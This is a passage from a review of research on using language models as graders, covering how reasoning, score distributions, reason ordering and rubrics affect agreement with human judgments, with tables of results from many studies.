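| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |
| Average of all 13 | 14.7 | 16.6 | 41.3 | 43.6 |

On easy pairs, removing the explanation made 10 of the 13 graders less stable. On hard pairs, it made 7 less stable and 6 more stable, with some large changes in both directions. Feng and colleagues suggest that weaker models need the explanation and the strongest can do without it, but the results fit this only loosely. GPT-4o mini, one of the least stable graders on hard pairs, became more stable without explanations. Qwen3 4B barely changed, while the larger Qwen3 30B became much less stable.

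Some of these graders, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, also have built-in reasoning. They could still reason before giving a verdict without an explanation, which may be why removing the explanation changed their results on hard pairs so little. Feng and colleagues varied built-in reasoning directly by setting the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to low, medium or high effort. Higher effort improved its consistency only slightly.

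A grader can also look stable by declaring ties, since one that called every pair a tie would have an instability of zero. This may explain why, on the hard mathematics questions, 9 of the 13 graders became more stable without explanations, even though mathematics is where reasoning improved Qwen3's accuracy most. One capable model wrote all six answers to each question, so several may have been equally correct, and graders may have declared more ties when they gave only a verdict. The number of ties under each prompt would show whether this happened.

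Feng and colleagues defend their measure by showing that graders with low instability make fewer errors on benchmarks with known answers (the correlation is 0.80 on one and 0.89 on another). These correlations compare different models, so they don't show that a prompt which makes a given model more stable also makes it more accurate.

Jayarao and colleagues found large gains on Chat Hard, while Feng and colleagues found a reliable benefit only on easy pairs. The different meanings of "hard" in the two tests can explain this apparent conflict. In Chat Hard, one answer is better but the other's errors are hard to spot, and more reasoning helps a grader find them. In the hard version of SAGE, the answers may hardly differ in quality, in which case more reasoning can't help. Humans struggled with these pairs too. When different people judged the same pair in opposite orders, their verdicts conflicted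 33% of the time, compared with 14.5% on easy pairs.

### Summaries and translations

Summaries and translations can be graded more objectively than matters of taste, but less objectively than mathematics. A grader can check whether a summary contradicts its source, but deciding whether it selects the most important points takes more judgment. In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) compared models with built-in reasoning to similar models without it, using the same prompts for both. For summaries, they used the G-Eval method and measured agreement with humans by Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how often two graders put a pair of texts in the same order. For translations, they had the models list and classify errors, and measured agreement by ordinary correlation.

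In each cell below, the reasoning model comes first. "R1" followed by another model's name refers to a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Reasoning model / ordinary model | Factual consistency of summaries | Relevance of summaries | Average of four summary qualities | English-to-German translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 0.565 / 0.331 | 0.303 / 0.446 | 0.351 / 0.399 | 0.364 / 0.490 |
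| R1 Llama 70B / Llama 3.3 70B | 0.228 / 0.293 | 0.322 / 0.437 | 0.315 / 0.375 | 0.421 / 0.590 |
| R1 Qwen 32B / Qwen2.5 32B | 0.540 / 0.449 | 0.304 / 0.404 | 0.355 / 0.393 | 0.388 / 0.521 |
| R1 Llama 8B / Llama 3.1 8B | 0.251 / 0.312 | 0.128 / 0.364 | 0.174 / 0.228 | 0.310 / 0.476 |
| o3-mini, high effort / GPT-4o mini | 0.242 / 0.430 | 0.311 / 0.370 | 0.337 / 0.346 | 0.577 / 0.410 |

The reasoning model had the lower average on summaries in all five pairs. It was also worse at judging relevance in all five, as one would expect if reasoning does little for matters of judgment. The results for factual consistency are harder to explain. It is the easiest of the four qualities to check, and DeepSeek-R1 was far better at it than its counterpart, but the reasoning model did worse in three of the five pairs.

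The pairs are only approximate matches. DeepSeek-R1 had further training that DeepSeek-V3 did not, and this may have weakened other skills. GPT-4o mini is only the presumed counterpart of o3-mini. A reasoning model may therefore do poorly because of its training rather than because of the reasoning it wrote about a particular summary.

The o3-mini results allow a fairer comparison because Larionov and colleagues ran the same model at three levels of reasoning effort. On English-to-German translation, its correlation with human scores rose from 0.471 at low effort to 0.517 at medium and 0.577 at high. Chinese-to-English translation showed a similar rise (0.491 to 0.568), while Hebrew-to-English translation hardly changed. On summaries, effort made almost no difference, with averages of 0.335, 0.333 and 0.337. These results support the distinction between checkable and subjective tasks better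 than the comparison between models does, since the translation prompt requires the grader to look for particular errors.

Even for translation, the benefit of reasoning depends on what the grades are for. Larionov and colleagues also tested how often each grader's scores on many sentences identified the better of two translation systems. All the graders were right in 90% to 94% of cases, and no reasoning model differed from its counterpart by more than 2.4 points. Someone who only wants to know which system is better would gain little from reasoning, because errors on individual sentences largely average out.

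### Free-form and structured reasoning in mathematics

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a 2026 study, compared language-model graders' scores with human grades on solutions to competition mathematics problems, where reasoning ought to help most if it helps with checking. Prompting the graders to reason without constraints often made them less consistent and had no significant effect on their performance. Deliberately structured reasoning often brought their scores closer to the human grades than scoring without reasoning did.

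For example, a free-form prompt might read, "Think step by step about this proof, then give it a mark." A structured prompt might tell the grader to list the proof's claims, check whether each follows from the ones before, note the first gap, and only then decide on a mark. The free-form prompt lets the grader's reasoning wander, which Zhang and colleagues identified as the way reasoning does harm. The structured prompt also adds written criteria, so part of its benefit may come from the criteria.

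Structure helped models optimised for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1, the most, so built-in reasoning evidently doesn't make the instructions irrelevant. The task, as well as the kind of reasoning, may explain the contrast with Qwen3's large gains in mathematics. A grader can choose between a correct and an incorrect solution by finding one decisive error, but to mark a competition solution it must also decide how much the error matters.

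The most reliable method in the study, comparative prompting, was simpler than either kind of reasoning. The grader compares the student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass. Judged by correlation with human grades, this method was among the three best for all five models and the best for three of them. The result agrees with the small test by Zheng and colleagues, where a separately generated solution reduced grading errors more than prompted reasoning did.

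*Mixture of Graders*, a related study of 13 strategies, qualifies this advice. It finds that comparative prompting is best on average, but in hindsight another strategy was best for 76% of problems. That figure is weak evidence that the best strategy depends on the problem, because 13 equally good strategies with random errors would produce an even higher one (12 in 13, or 92%). However, the differences between problems are at least partly predictable, since a model trained to choose a strategy from the problem and its reference answer beat the best fixed strategy, reducing the average squared error by up to 27.8%.

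### More steps and newer models

*Rethinking LLM Judges* tests three pipelines that have the model reason in several rounds: G-Eval, debate between graders, and Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to check its own draft and then answers them. All three consistently did worse than simpler methods. In a separate test of automated grading, the American research institute RAND also found that a single rubric gave more accurate scores than more complex pipelines.

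Feng and colleagues found that the stability of verdicts depends on whether the graders talk to one another. Panels of three different models, which judged separately and then pooled their verdicts, were slightly more stable than their best member. On easy pairs, instability fell from 7.2% to 6.7% for a strong panel and from 13.3% to 11.6% for a weaker one. Debate between several copies of Qwen3 4B raised instability from 12.9% to 33.4%.

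In one case, debate seemed to help compared with giving only a verdict, but it was still worse than writing one ordinary explanation. On hard pairs, the instability of Qwen3 30B was 64.9% when it gave only a verdict, 51.8% with debate, and 41.3% when it wrote an explanation by itself. Graders in a debate can pass their errors on to each other, whereas random errors in separate verdicts can cancel out.

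The teams led by Jayarao, Zhang, Larionov and Feng tested no models released after 2025, and the two tests of Qwen3 used small versions. *Reasoning Is Not Free* and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* both measure how much reasoning helps a model that often fails without it. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained less from reasoning, so the large improvements with Qwen3 may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026.

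*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes grading on the mathematics evaluation platform MathArena, which uses more recent models but does not switch their reasoning off. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade each proof and can run code to check it. When their marks lie within one point of each other on a seven-point scale, MathArena takes the lowest, because its researchers have found that LLM graders tend to be too generous. This mainly corrects how strict the grading is. The researchers also found that small problems in rubric wording often misled the graders, so the instructions still matter with stronger models.

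MathArena's graders use a rubric that one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, drafts from several reference solutions. Like comparative prompting, the rubric gives graders something definite to check against. A film plot or a research idea has no reference solution, so a model judging its originality would need earlier work to compare it with, as GPT-5 had in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*.

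## What reasoning does to the spread of possible scores

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, but users usually see only the most probable one and can't tell how close the decision was. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, argue that step-by-step reasoning narrows the spread of these probabilities. Without an analysis, a model may give 5 and 6 nearly equal chances. Once it has written that a plot is competent but familiar, one score fits that analysis best and gets almost all the probability. They call this sharpening and found that it often makes a grader worse at telling better texts from worse ones.

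### The most likely score and the average score

The mode of a distribution is its most probable score. The mean is the average of all the scores, each weighted by its probability:

mean = Σ s × p(s)

In this invented example, the same grader scores two texts, first without reasoning and then with it.

| | Chance of 4 | Chance of 5 | Chance of 6 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, no reasoning | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 5 | 5.45 |
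| Text B, no reasoning | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 5 | 4.55 |
| Text A, reasoning | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 5 | 5.02 |
| Text B, reasoning | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 5 | 4.98 |

Both texts have a modal score of 5, with and without reasoning. A has the higher mean score, but reasoning shrinks the gap from 0.90 to 0.04, and the gap would be zero if the grader were completely certain. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the information lost by taking the mode as a main reason why a grader's scores can conflict with its own head-to-head choices.

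Narrowing does harm when reasoning leads the grader to give the same score to texts it could faintly tell apart. But narrowing isn't always harmful. If the analysis had led the grader to 6 for A and 4 for B, the gap between them would have grown.

### What happened to accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested four models as graders on pairs of answers from RewardBench and MT-Bench, using only the MT-Bench pairs on which the human judges were unanimous. In the pointwise test, the grader scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, with or without a short explanation first. It earned a full point for scoring the better answer higher and half a point for a tie. Like the tests of Qwen3, this measures discrimination rather than severity.

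On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's possible scores averaged 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without, on a scale shrunk to run from 0 to 1. That is about 0.3 points with reasoning and 0.8 without on the original nine-point scale. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Grader | Mode, reasoning | Mode, no reasoning | Mean, reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
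| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Dropping the explanation raised accuracy by 1.4 points on average when Wang and colleagues used the mode, and by 6.5 points when they used the mean. For GPT-4o, reasoning raised accuracy by 1.1 points under the mode but lowered it by 0.6 under the mean. An experiment that records only the written score can't detect the loss under the mean.

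Ties account for most of the mean's advantage. Without reasoning, Llama's modes tied on 35% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean was higher for the better answer in 69% of those ties. With reasoning, the modes tied on only 27% of pairs, and the mean was higher for the better answer in 60% of those. Reasoning therefore broke some ties and left less information in the score distributions of the remaining ones.

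Wang and colleagues also had the graders score both answers in one prompt. Across both scoring formats, using the mean, graders did better without reasoning than with it in 30 of 40 comparisons. These comparisons cover four models in two formats on the same five sets of questions, so they are far from 40 independent trials. The result also rests on one reasoning prompt per format and on models from 2024 or earlier that have no built-in reasoning. A long analysis that finds a real error could still be worth more than the information it removes from the spread of possible scores.

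### Choosing between two texts

Reasoning was more useful when the grader had to name the better of two answers without scoring either, a format that Wang and colleagues call pairwise ranking. With the mean, reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2% for Llama and from 59.1% to 63.9% for Mistral. Without reasoning, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, which is worse than guessing, so it may have been misusing the answer symbols as well as judging badly. GPT-4o did better without reasoning on RewardBench (90.5% against 88.6%) but worse on MT-Bench (85.9% against 87.3%).

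Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts is harder for a model, so a weak model gains more from reasoning through the comparison than it loses from the lost information. This fits the large gains that Jayarao and colleagues found when small Qwen3 models reasoned before choosing an answer. Scoring both answers in one prompt removed most of the need for an explanation, perhaps because writing two scores is itself an intermediate step.

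### Why a narrow spread is not reliability

A grader that puts 98% of its probability on one score looks sure of itself, and a user might take that as a sign of a reliable grade. But the figure describes the score that follows from one particular analysis. Another run might produce a different analysis and a different score. If S is the score and A the analysis, the total variation between runs has two parts:

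Var(S) = E[Var(S | A)] + Var(E[S | A])

The first term is the uncertainty that remains once an analysis is written, and the second is the disagreement between analyses. Wang and colleagues measured the spread after a single analysis of each text, so their figures for reasoning leave out the second term. Suppose half of a model's possible analyses lead it to give a 4 with certainty, and the other half lead it to give a 6 with certainty. Each run would show a spread of zero, but two runs would differ by two points half the time.

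In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models judge whether answers to medical and scientific questions met given criteria, and asked for each verdict five times. The verdicts were most consistent when the models gave only a verdict, and less consistent when they also wrote a critique before or after it. One of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, uses built-in reasoning even when asked for only a verdict.

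A narrow spread is only weak evidence that people would agree on the grade. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human judgments each, Wang and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's pointwise scores were more uncertain where the humans disagreed. The correlation was 0.21 with reasoning and 0.24 without, which is far too weak for the spread to replace a second human opinion.

### When the probabilities are hidden

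Calculating a mean requires the probabilities, which some companies don't disclose. Others disclose only some of them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a commercial service that returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. This is enough for a scale from 1 to 9, but Wang and colleagues found that on a scale from 1 to 99, some of GPT-4o's probability fell outside the top 20.

A user can instead ask for the score many times, with random sampling turned on, and average the replies. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) uses about 100 replies per text to estimate the probability-weighted mean that Liu and colleagues proposed in G-Eval. For texts A and B without reasoning, a single score has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the standard error would be about 0.16 for an average of 10 scores and 0.05 for an average of 100. The two texts' means are 0.90 apart, so 10 scores for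 each would usually be enough to tell them apart. If each run includes a new analysis, averaging also evens out the differences between analyses.

A single score can be unrepresentative. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), ten ratings of the same response often disagreed, and at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one. Averaging can't help, however, if a grader gives nearly everything the same score, because two solutions that receive a 10 on every run will still tie. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 graders scored most solutions to research-level mathematics problems close to 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS graders used much more of the scale.

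### Training a grader to reason and score

Developers can also train a model so that its mean score is accurate after it has reasoned. Ordinary training treats scores as unrelated labels. If the correct score is 1, putting high probability on 5 costs the model no more than putting it on 2. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, replace this with a penalty on the squared distance between the model's mean and the correct score, and keep the usual training on the text of the analysis. For a text x, an analysis a and a correct score y*, training minimises

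λ (Σ y × p(y | x, a) − y*)² − log p(a, y* | x)

where λ sets the weight of the numerical error. Training has two stages:

1. The model learns from about 100,000 examples with analyses and scores by GPT-4.
2. The trained model writes its own analyses of the same examples. Chiang and colleagues discard its scores, pair its analyses with the original scores, and train a fresh copy of the starting model on them.

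The second stage matters because the model has to score from its own analyses when it is used, rather than from GPT-4's. After the first stage, its typical error on the training examples was 0.12 points with GPT-4's analyses and 0.63 with its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 with either the analyses used in training or new ones.

Chiang and colleagues compared TRACT with ordinary training and with the squared-error method without reasoning. For graders built on Mistral 7B, they measured the average correlation with the reference scores across four test sets.

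| | Ordinary training, one written score | Squared-error training, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.488 | 0.623 |
| Reasoning | 0.557 | 0.650 (TRACT) |

Reasoning helped in both columns, but changing the training and using the mean helped more. With squared-error training, reasoning added only 0.027 to the correlation, and about two-thirds of that came from one test set, MT Bench. Without the second stage, the correlation with reasoning was 0.556, lower than with no reasoning.

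TRACT also shows that reasoning can leave some information in the probabilities. When Chiang and colleagues trained a model in the ordinary way on its own analyses, its written scores had a correlation of 0.521, while the mean scores calculated from its probabilities had a correlation of 0.617. The training scores came from GPT-4, so a grader trained this way may also learn GPT-4's mistakes. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities.

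In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the idea with reinforcement learning. The model generates different analyses, and training favors those that bring its mean score close to the correct one. With Qwen3-32B, this raised the average correlation by 0.084 over a supervised baseline. They also prove that the expected correct score, given the information available to the grader, both minimizes squared error and maximizes ordinary correlation.

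### Whether reasons should come before the score

A model writes from left to right, so its reasons can influence the score only if they come first. Yet *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* found that ChatGPT's scores agreed with human ratings at least as well when it explained them afterwards as when it gave only a number. The explanation came too late to cause any gain, but the request for it might have done so, since it changes the prompt and lets the model reply with more than a number.

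*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the orders on 700 real chatbot conversations that experts had scored from 1 to 5. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Grader | Reasons first | Score first | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.245 | 0.564 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.697 |

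Agreement was lowest for all three models when the reason came first, although most of the gaps are small. Qwen3-Max did best when it gave the score before the reason, yet Sun and colleagues read its result as evidence that stronger models benefit from explicit reasoning. For Qwen2.5-14B, alpha dropped by 0.32, while ordinary correlation dropped only from 0.582 to 0.476. Only alpha reflects severity, so much of its drop was probably a change in how the model used the scale. Each reason was a single sentence, which left little room for careful checking.

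Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, directly measured how giving reasons changes the average score. They had four OpenAI models rate problems in 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). In one format, an early GPT-4 averaged 3.13 with no reasons, 3.26 with reasons after the score and 5.34 with reasons first. A later GPT-4's average hardly changed, at 7.69 with the score first and 7.54 with reasons first.

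The prompt may have caused part of the shift. One of its rules gave more weight to the number of issues than to their impact, and a model that lists the issues before scoring has more to count. When Chen, Chu and Nakayama removed this and the other special rules in a test on one set of dialogues, the differences between formats shrank. They suggest that giving reasons before the score may produce a fuller evaluation, but they did not compare the scores with human ones, so the results show only that the early GPT-4 became harsher.

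*Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (2023) also found that ChatGPT gave lower scores after writing reasons. Its scores for different texts were closer together, and its performance fell slightly. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, models that wrote the critique first approved fewer answers, both good and bad, than models that gave the verdict first. Giving the verdict and then the critique was the most accurate of the three formats in five of eight settings, but accuracy was measured against the majority vote of three stronger models, not the judgment of human experts.

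## What written criteria and score descriptions change

A rubric can give a grader a definition of quality, a meaning for each score, and facts about the right answer. For the library umbrellas, the definition might be "originality is how far a service differs from those that already exist". A description such as "3: a known idea in a new setting" gives a score its meaning. The facts might include that some cities already have umbrella-rental schemes. A grader that didn't know about those schemes could apply the definition and the scale perfectly and still score the idea too high. Most experiments supply at least two of the three together, so working out which one made the difference takes some care.

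### Criteria, reference answers and reasoning in one experiment

Yamauchi and colleagues varied criteria, reference answers and reasoning in the same experiment. They used BIGGEN-Bench, which has a handwritten rubric for every question. It covers nine kinds of task, including following instructions, reasoning and using tools. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B graded answers from three older models, scoring each answer five times. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4o's average scores and human scores.

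| The prompt contains | Score only | Reasoning, then score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and a reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Criteria | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| A reference answer | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Criteria helped far more than reasoning. They raised the correlation by 0.075 to 0.094 when the grader had a reference answer, and by 0.151 to 0.219 when it didn't. Reasoning added 0.065 when the grader had neither criteria nor a reference answer, 0.021 when it had only the reference answer, and almost nothing when it had criteria. A plausible explanation is that a model reasoning without criteria uses its analysis to work out what a good answer would need, which a rubric already states.

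The reference answer added 0.148 to direct scoring without criteria but only 0.023 with them, so the two seem to supply some of the same information. This makes sense because each rubric is specific to its question. An invented rubric for "Why is the sea salty?" might define a score of 3 as "mentions rivers but not the minerals they carry." The grader can also learn the right answer from that definition. The experiment therefore tested all three kinds of content, and it can't fully separate the effect of defining quality from the effect of supplying facts.

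The comparison also had no condition without criteria. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed the rubric, they used a general prompt that still asked the grader to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The comparison therefore shows the gain from replacing a general list of criteria with a rubric written for one question. A single rubric written for a thousand research proposals is closer to the general list.

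According to *SPRI* (2025), BIGGEN-Bench's human raters scored the answers with the same rubrics that the grader receives. Without the rubric in its prompt, the model has to match people who followed instructions it hasn't seen. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can follow a written standard, but weaker evidence that a rubric would bring a model closer to experts who judge by their own standards.

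Reasoning had a clearer effect on consistency. Without criteria, it raised Krippendorff's alpha across the five scores from 0.818 to 0.909, but with criteria and a reference answer, alpha was about 0.91 with or without reasoning. The grader that reasoned with neither criteria nor a reference answer was nearly as consistent as the one given both, with an alpha of 0.896, but it was much less accurate, with a correlation with humans of only 0.487.

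### Averaging five scores

Yamauchi and colleagues compared the average of five sampled scores with a single score generated without random sampling. With the full prompt and no reasoning, averaging raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.636 to 0.664. Using the median gave 0.651, and using the most frequent score gave 0.643. For Llama, which always reasoned before scoring, averaging raised the correlation from 0.593 to 0.641. An average can reflect a split between two scores, the same advantage that Wang and colleagues found in the mean of a model's possible scores.

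Averaging several scores can also provide some of the benefit of reasoning. When GPT-4o had a reference answer but no criteria, a single score had a correlation of 0.507 without reasoning and 0.571 with it. The average of five scores without reasoning reached 0.570. If a study takes only one score per text, the gain it measures from reasoning may therefore be one that averaging a few scores without reasoning would also have produced.

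### How much description the scores need

To test the effect of describing what each score means, Yamauchi and colleagues kept the general statement of what to assess and removed some of the score descriptions. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with human scores, though describing all five did almost as well. The scores stayed consistent in every version. Apparently, the grader can infer the middle scores from descriptions of the two ends, which show the scale's direction and range.

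A correlation can't show whether the descriptions of middle scores affect how harshly a grader scores. Anyone who needs the scores themselves, for example to apply a pass mark, should therefore compare the grader's average with human averages before removing those descriptions.

Longer rubrics did not help much with essays either. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, compared a full rubric, a simplified one and no rubric on essays by English learners. Three of the four models were about as accurate with the simplified rubric as with the full one, and the fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse with more detail. Shortening a rubric can trim both the definition of quality and the score descriptions, so this experiment tested the two together.

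What a score description refers to may matter more than its length. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that graders come closest to human raters when a description refers to something visible in the text. They do worse when its meaning depends on the raters' habits or on a population the grader never sees. For example, raters who have read hundreds of learners' essays will take "good cohesion" to mean good for a learner, but a model may apply the standard for writers in general. The study can't rule out other causes, such as a shared tendency among models to avoid top scores.

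Using fewer scores can also make a scale clearer. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of long research reports, graders decided whether a report met each criterion. Agreement with humans, measured by F1 averaged over the classes, was between 0.72 and 0.76 when graders could choose only met or not met, and between 0.53 and 0.57 when they could also give partial credit. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without improving discrimination. The figures don't establish that, because two choices are easier to match than three. With evenly split classes, random guessing would give an F1 of about 0.50 for two choices and 0.33 for three, a gap almost as large as the one they found.

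Some prompts include a rule for awarding a score as well as a description of it. A prompt in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) allows a 5 only when the response clearly matches the description and has no notable flaw, and otherwise caps the score at 4. The rule's stated purpose is "ensuring discrimination". Its most direct effect is stricter grading, since it lowers scores in doubtful cases. It would improve discrimination only if the responses that lost their 5 were worse than those that kept it.

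### Criteria written by people and by models

Writing a rubric for every question is a lot of work, so many systems ask the model to write its own. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*RubricBench*, 2026) tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of answers. They chose pairs that tend to mislead a grader, for instance because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Human annotators wrote a checklist for each question without seeing the answers. Most checklists have four to six yes-or-no items. They define quality and often include facts about the right answer, but they have no score descriptions.

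The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the grader chose the answer that humans preferred, for five of the seven models tested.

| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

All seven models scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Generating more rubrics did not close the gap. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with just two random items from the human checklist, but 58.0% with a complete rubric of its own.

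One question in the set reads, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human rubric requires an answer to point this out and ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so the grader prefers an answer that assumes a rate of 3% to one that asks. The human rubric gives the grader the crucial fact that the question can't be answered as it stands, which leaves much less to work out. Some of the 22 to 28 points therefore come from help with the problem and not just from a better definition of quality.

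Graders also made mistakes with correct rubrics, which is one reason accuracy levelled off at around 85%. In one case, the checklist required a complete piece of replacement code. The grader noted that one answer lacked it, but treated the requirement as one consideration among several and chose that answer for its better explanation.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, argue that models write poor rubrics because they describe what good answers have in common. Clarity and completeness are fine qualities, but two close competitors may both have them. Their method learns criteria from 36,591 examples in which one answer to a question is preferred to another. A model proposes criteria that tell the two answers apart, and these go into a bank of about a thousand. For a new question x with answers a and b, the method computes

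F(x, a, b) = Σ αᵢ(x) × wᵢ × zᵢ(x, a, b)

where zᵢ records which answer is better on criterion i and by how much, αᵢ(x) is the criterion's relevance to the question, and wᵢ is its general importance. The grader uses the six criteria with the highest combined weight and prefers a if F is positive. After each round of training, the method looks for pairs that it still gets wrong or only just gets right, and adds criteria to separate them.

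On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B graded with 59.0% accuracy using its own rubrics, 82.8% using rubrics learned from past preferences and 83.1% using human rubrics. Most of the gain from the learned rubrics depended on learning how much each criterion should count. When Sun, Li and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%. It fell less, to 73.5%, when they asked the model what makes a good response instead of what separates two responses. The training examples come from HelpSteer3, one of the collections that RubricBench draws on. Sun, Li and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the method could still have learned the preferences of that collection's annotators.

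Learned and human rubrics had almost the same accuracy but led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. In one such pair, the request was to polish a personal statement. The learned criteria favored an answer with neatly organized suggestions, while the human rubric required a revised text and so favored the answer that supplied one.

Graders that wrote their own rubrics did not reliably do better than graders with none. In RubricBench, GPT-4o mini gained 6.5 points from writing its own. In the tests by Sun, Li and colleagues, the same model lost 4.3 points, and the average across five graders was 57.3% with self-written rubrics and 57.4% without. On three general benchmarks of answer pairs, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% with no rubric, 78.5% with its own generic rubric and 87.2% with the learned one.

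### Rewriting vague guidelines

Some rubrics are too vague for a model to apply in the way their authors meant. In one set of guidelines for rating short stories, a 2 for complexity means "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements" and a 3 means that the story has some complexity but lacks depth in places. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, rewrote guidelines like these using texts that people had already scored:

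1. A reasoning model analyzes and scores each text up to 16 times, and the method keeps the first analysis whose score matches the human one.
2. A model summarizes the reasoning in a sample of these analyses as step-by-step instructions.
3. The method extracts short criticisms from analyses at each score level, groups similar ones, and has a model turn the most typical into new score descriptions.

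In the new guidelines, a story that scores 2 for complexity has few elements, and they are "underdeveloped, fragmented, or disconnected". Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested the guidelines with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on eight rating tasks covering stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot answers. Average agreement with humans, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.316 to 0.361 with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 and to 0.341 with analyses written by GPT-OSS-120B. Tau depends only on how the texts are ranked, so this is a gain in discrimination between texts.

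On three tasks, they also rewrote the instructions and the score descriptions separately, which tests the effect of defining the scores more directly than most experiments do. For factual consistency in summaries, new score descriptions raised tau from 0.166 to 0.185, while new instructions barely changed it (0.168). For the correctness of chatbot answers, new instructions helped more, raising tau from 0.354 to 0.374, compared with 0.359 for new descriptions. For how engaging a story is, either change alone raised tau from 0.303 to between 0.37 and 0.38, and making both raised it no further. The benefit of each change seems to depend on whether the instructions or the score descriptions were vague to begin with.

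The human scores provide information about how people use the scale, and this may be enough to explain the gain. The rewritten guidelines don't record how the human raters thought, because an analysis can reach the same score as a rater for different reasons. It can also match by chance. A model guessing at random on a five-point scale would match the human score at least once in 16 attempts in 97% of cases (1 − 0.8¹⁶).

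The average agreement coefficient among the four models also rose, from 0.580 to 0.621. On engagement, however, their agreement with one another fell from 0.883 to 0.810 while their agreement with humans rose, apparently because the original guidelines had led them all to the same mistaken reading. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), by contrast, clarifying a rubric without using human scores made graders agree more with each other but not with people. Clearer wording helps graders converge on one interpretation, but human judgments are needed to check that it is the intended one.

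### Fixing the interpretation and the scale

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a grader can fail even with a sound rubric. It may interpret the criteria differently from one prompt to the next, give reasons that nobody can check against the text, or use the scale differently from human raters. The paper's system, Rulers, addresses each of these. A model turns the rubric into a checklist once, and the grader uses the same checklist for every text. For each item, the grader marks a feature as absent, partly present or clearly present, and it supports its scores with quotations that a program checks against the text where possible. A statistical model trained on 200 human-scored texts then converts the results into final scores.

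Hong and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it reflects severity as well as ranking. To see how much of the improvement came from adjusting the scale, they applied the same conversion to scores from a plain prompt. These are the results for GPT-4o mini.

| Task | Plain prompt | Plain prompt, converted | Rulers |
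|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
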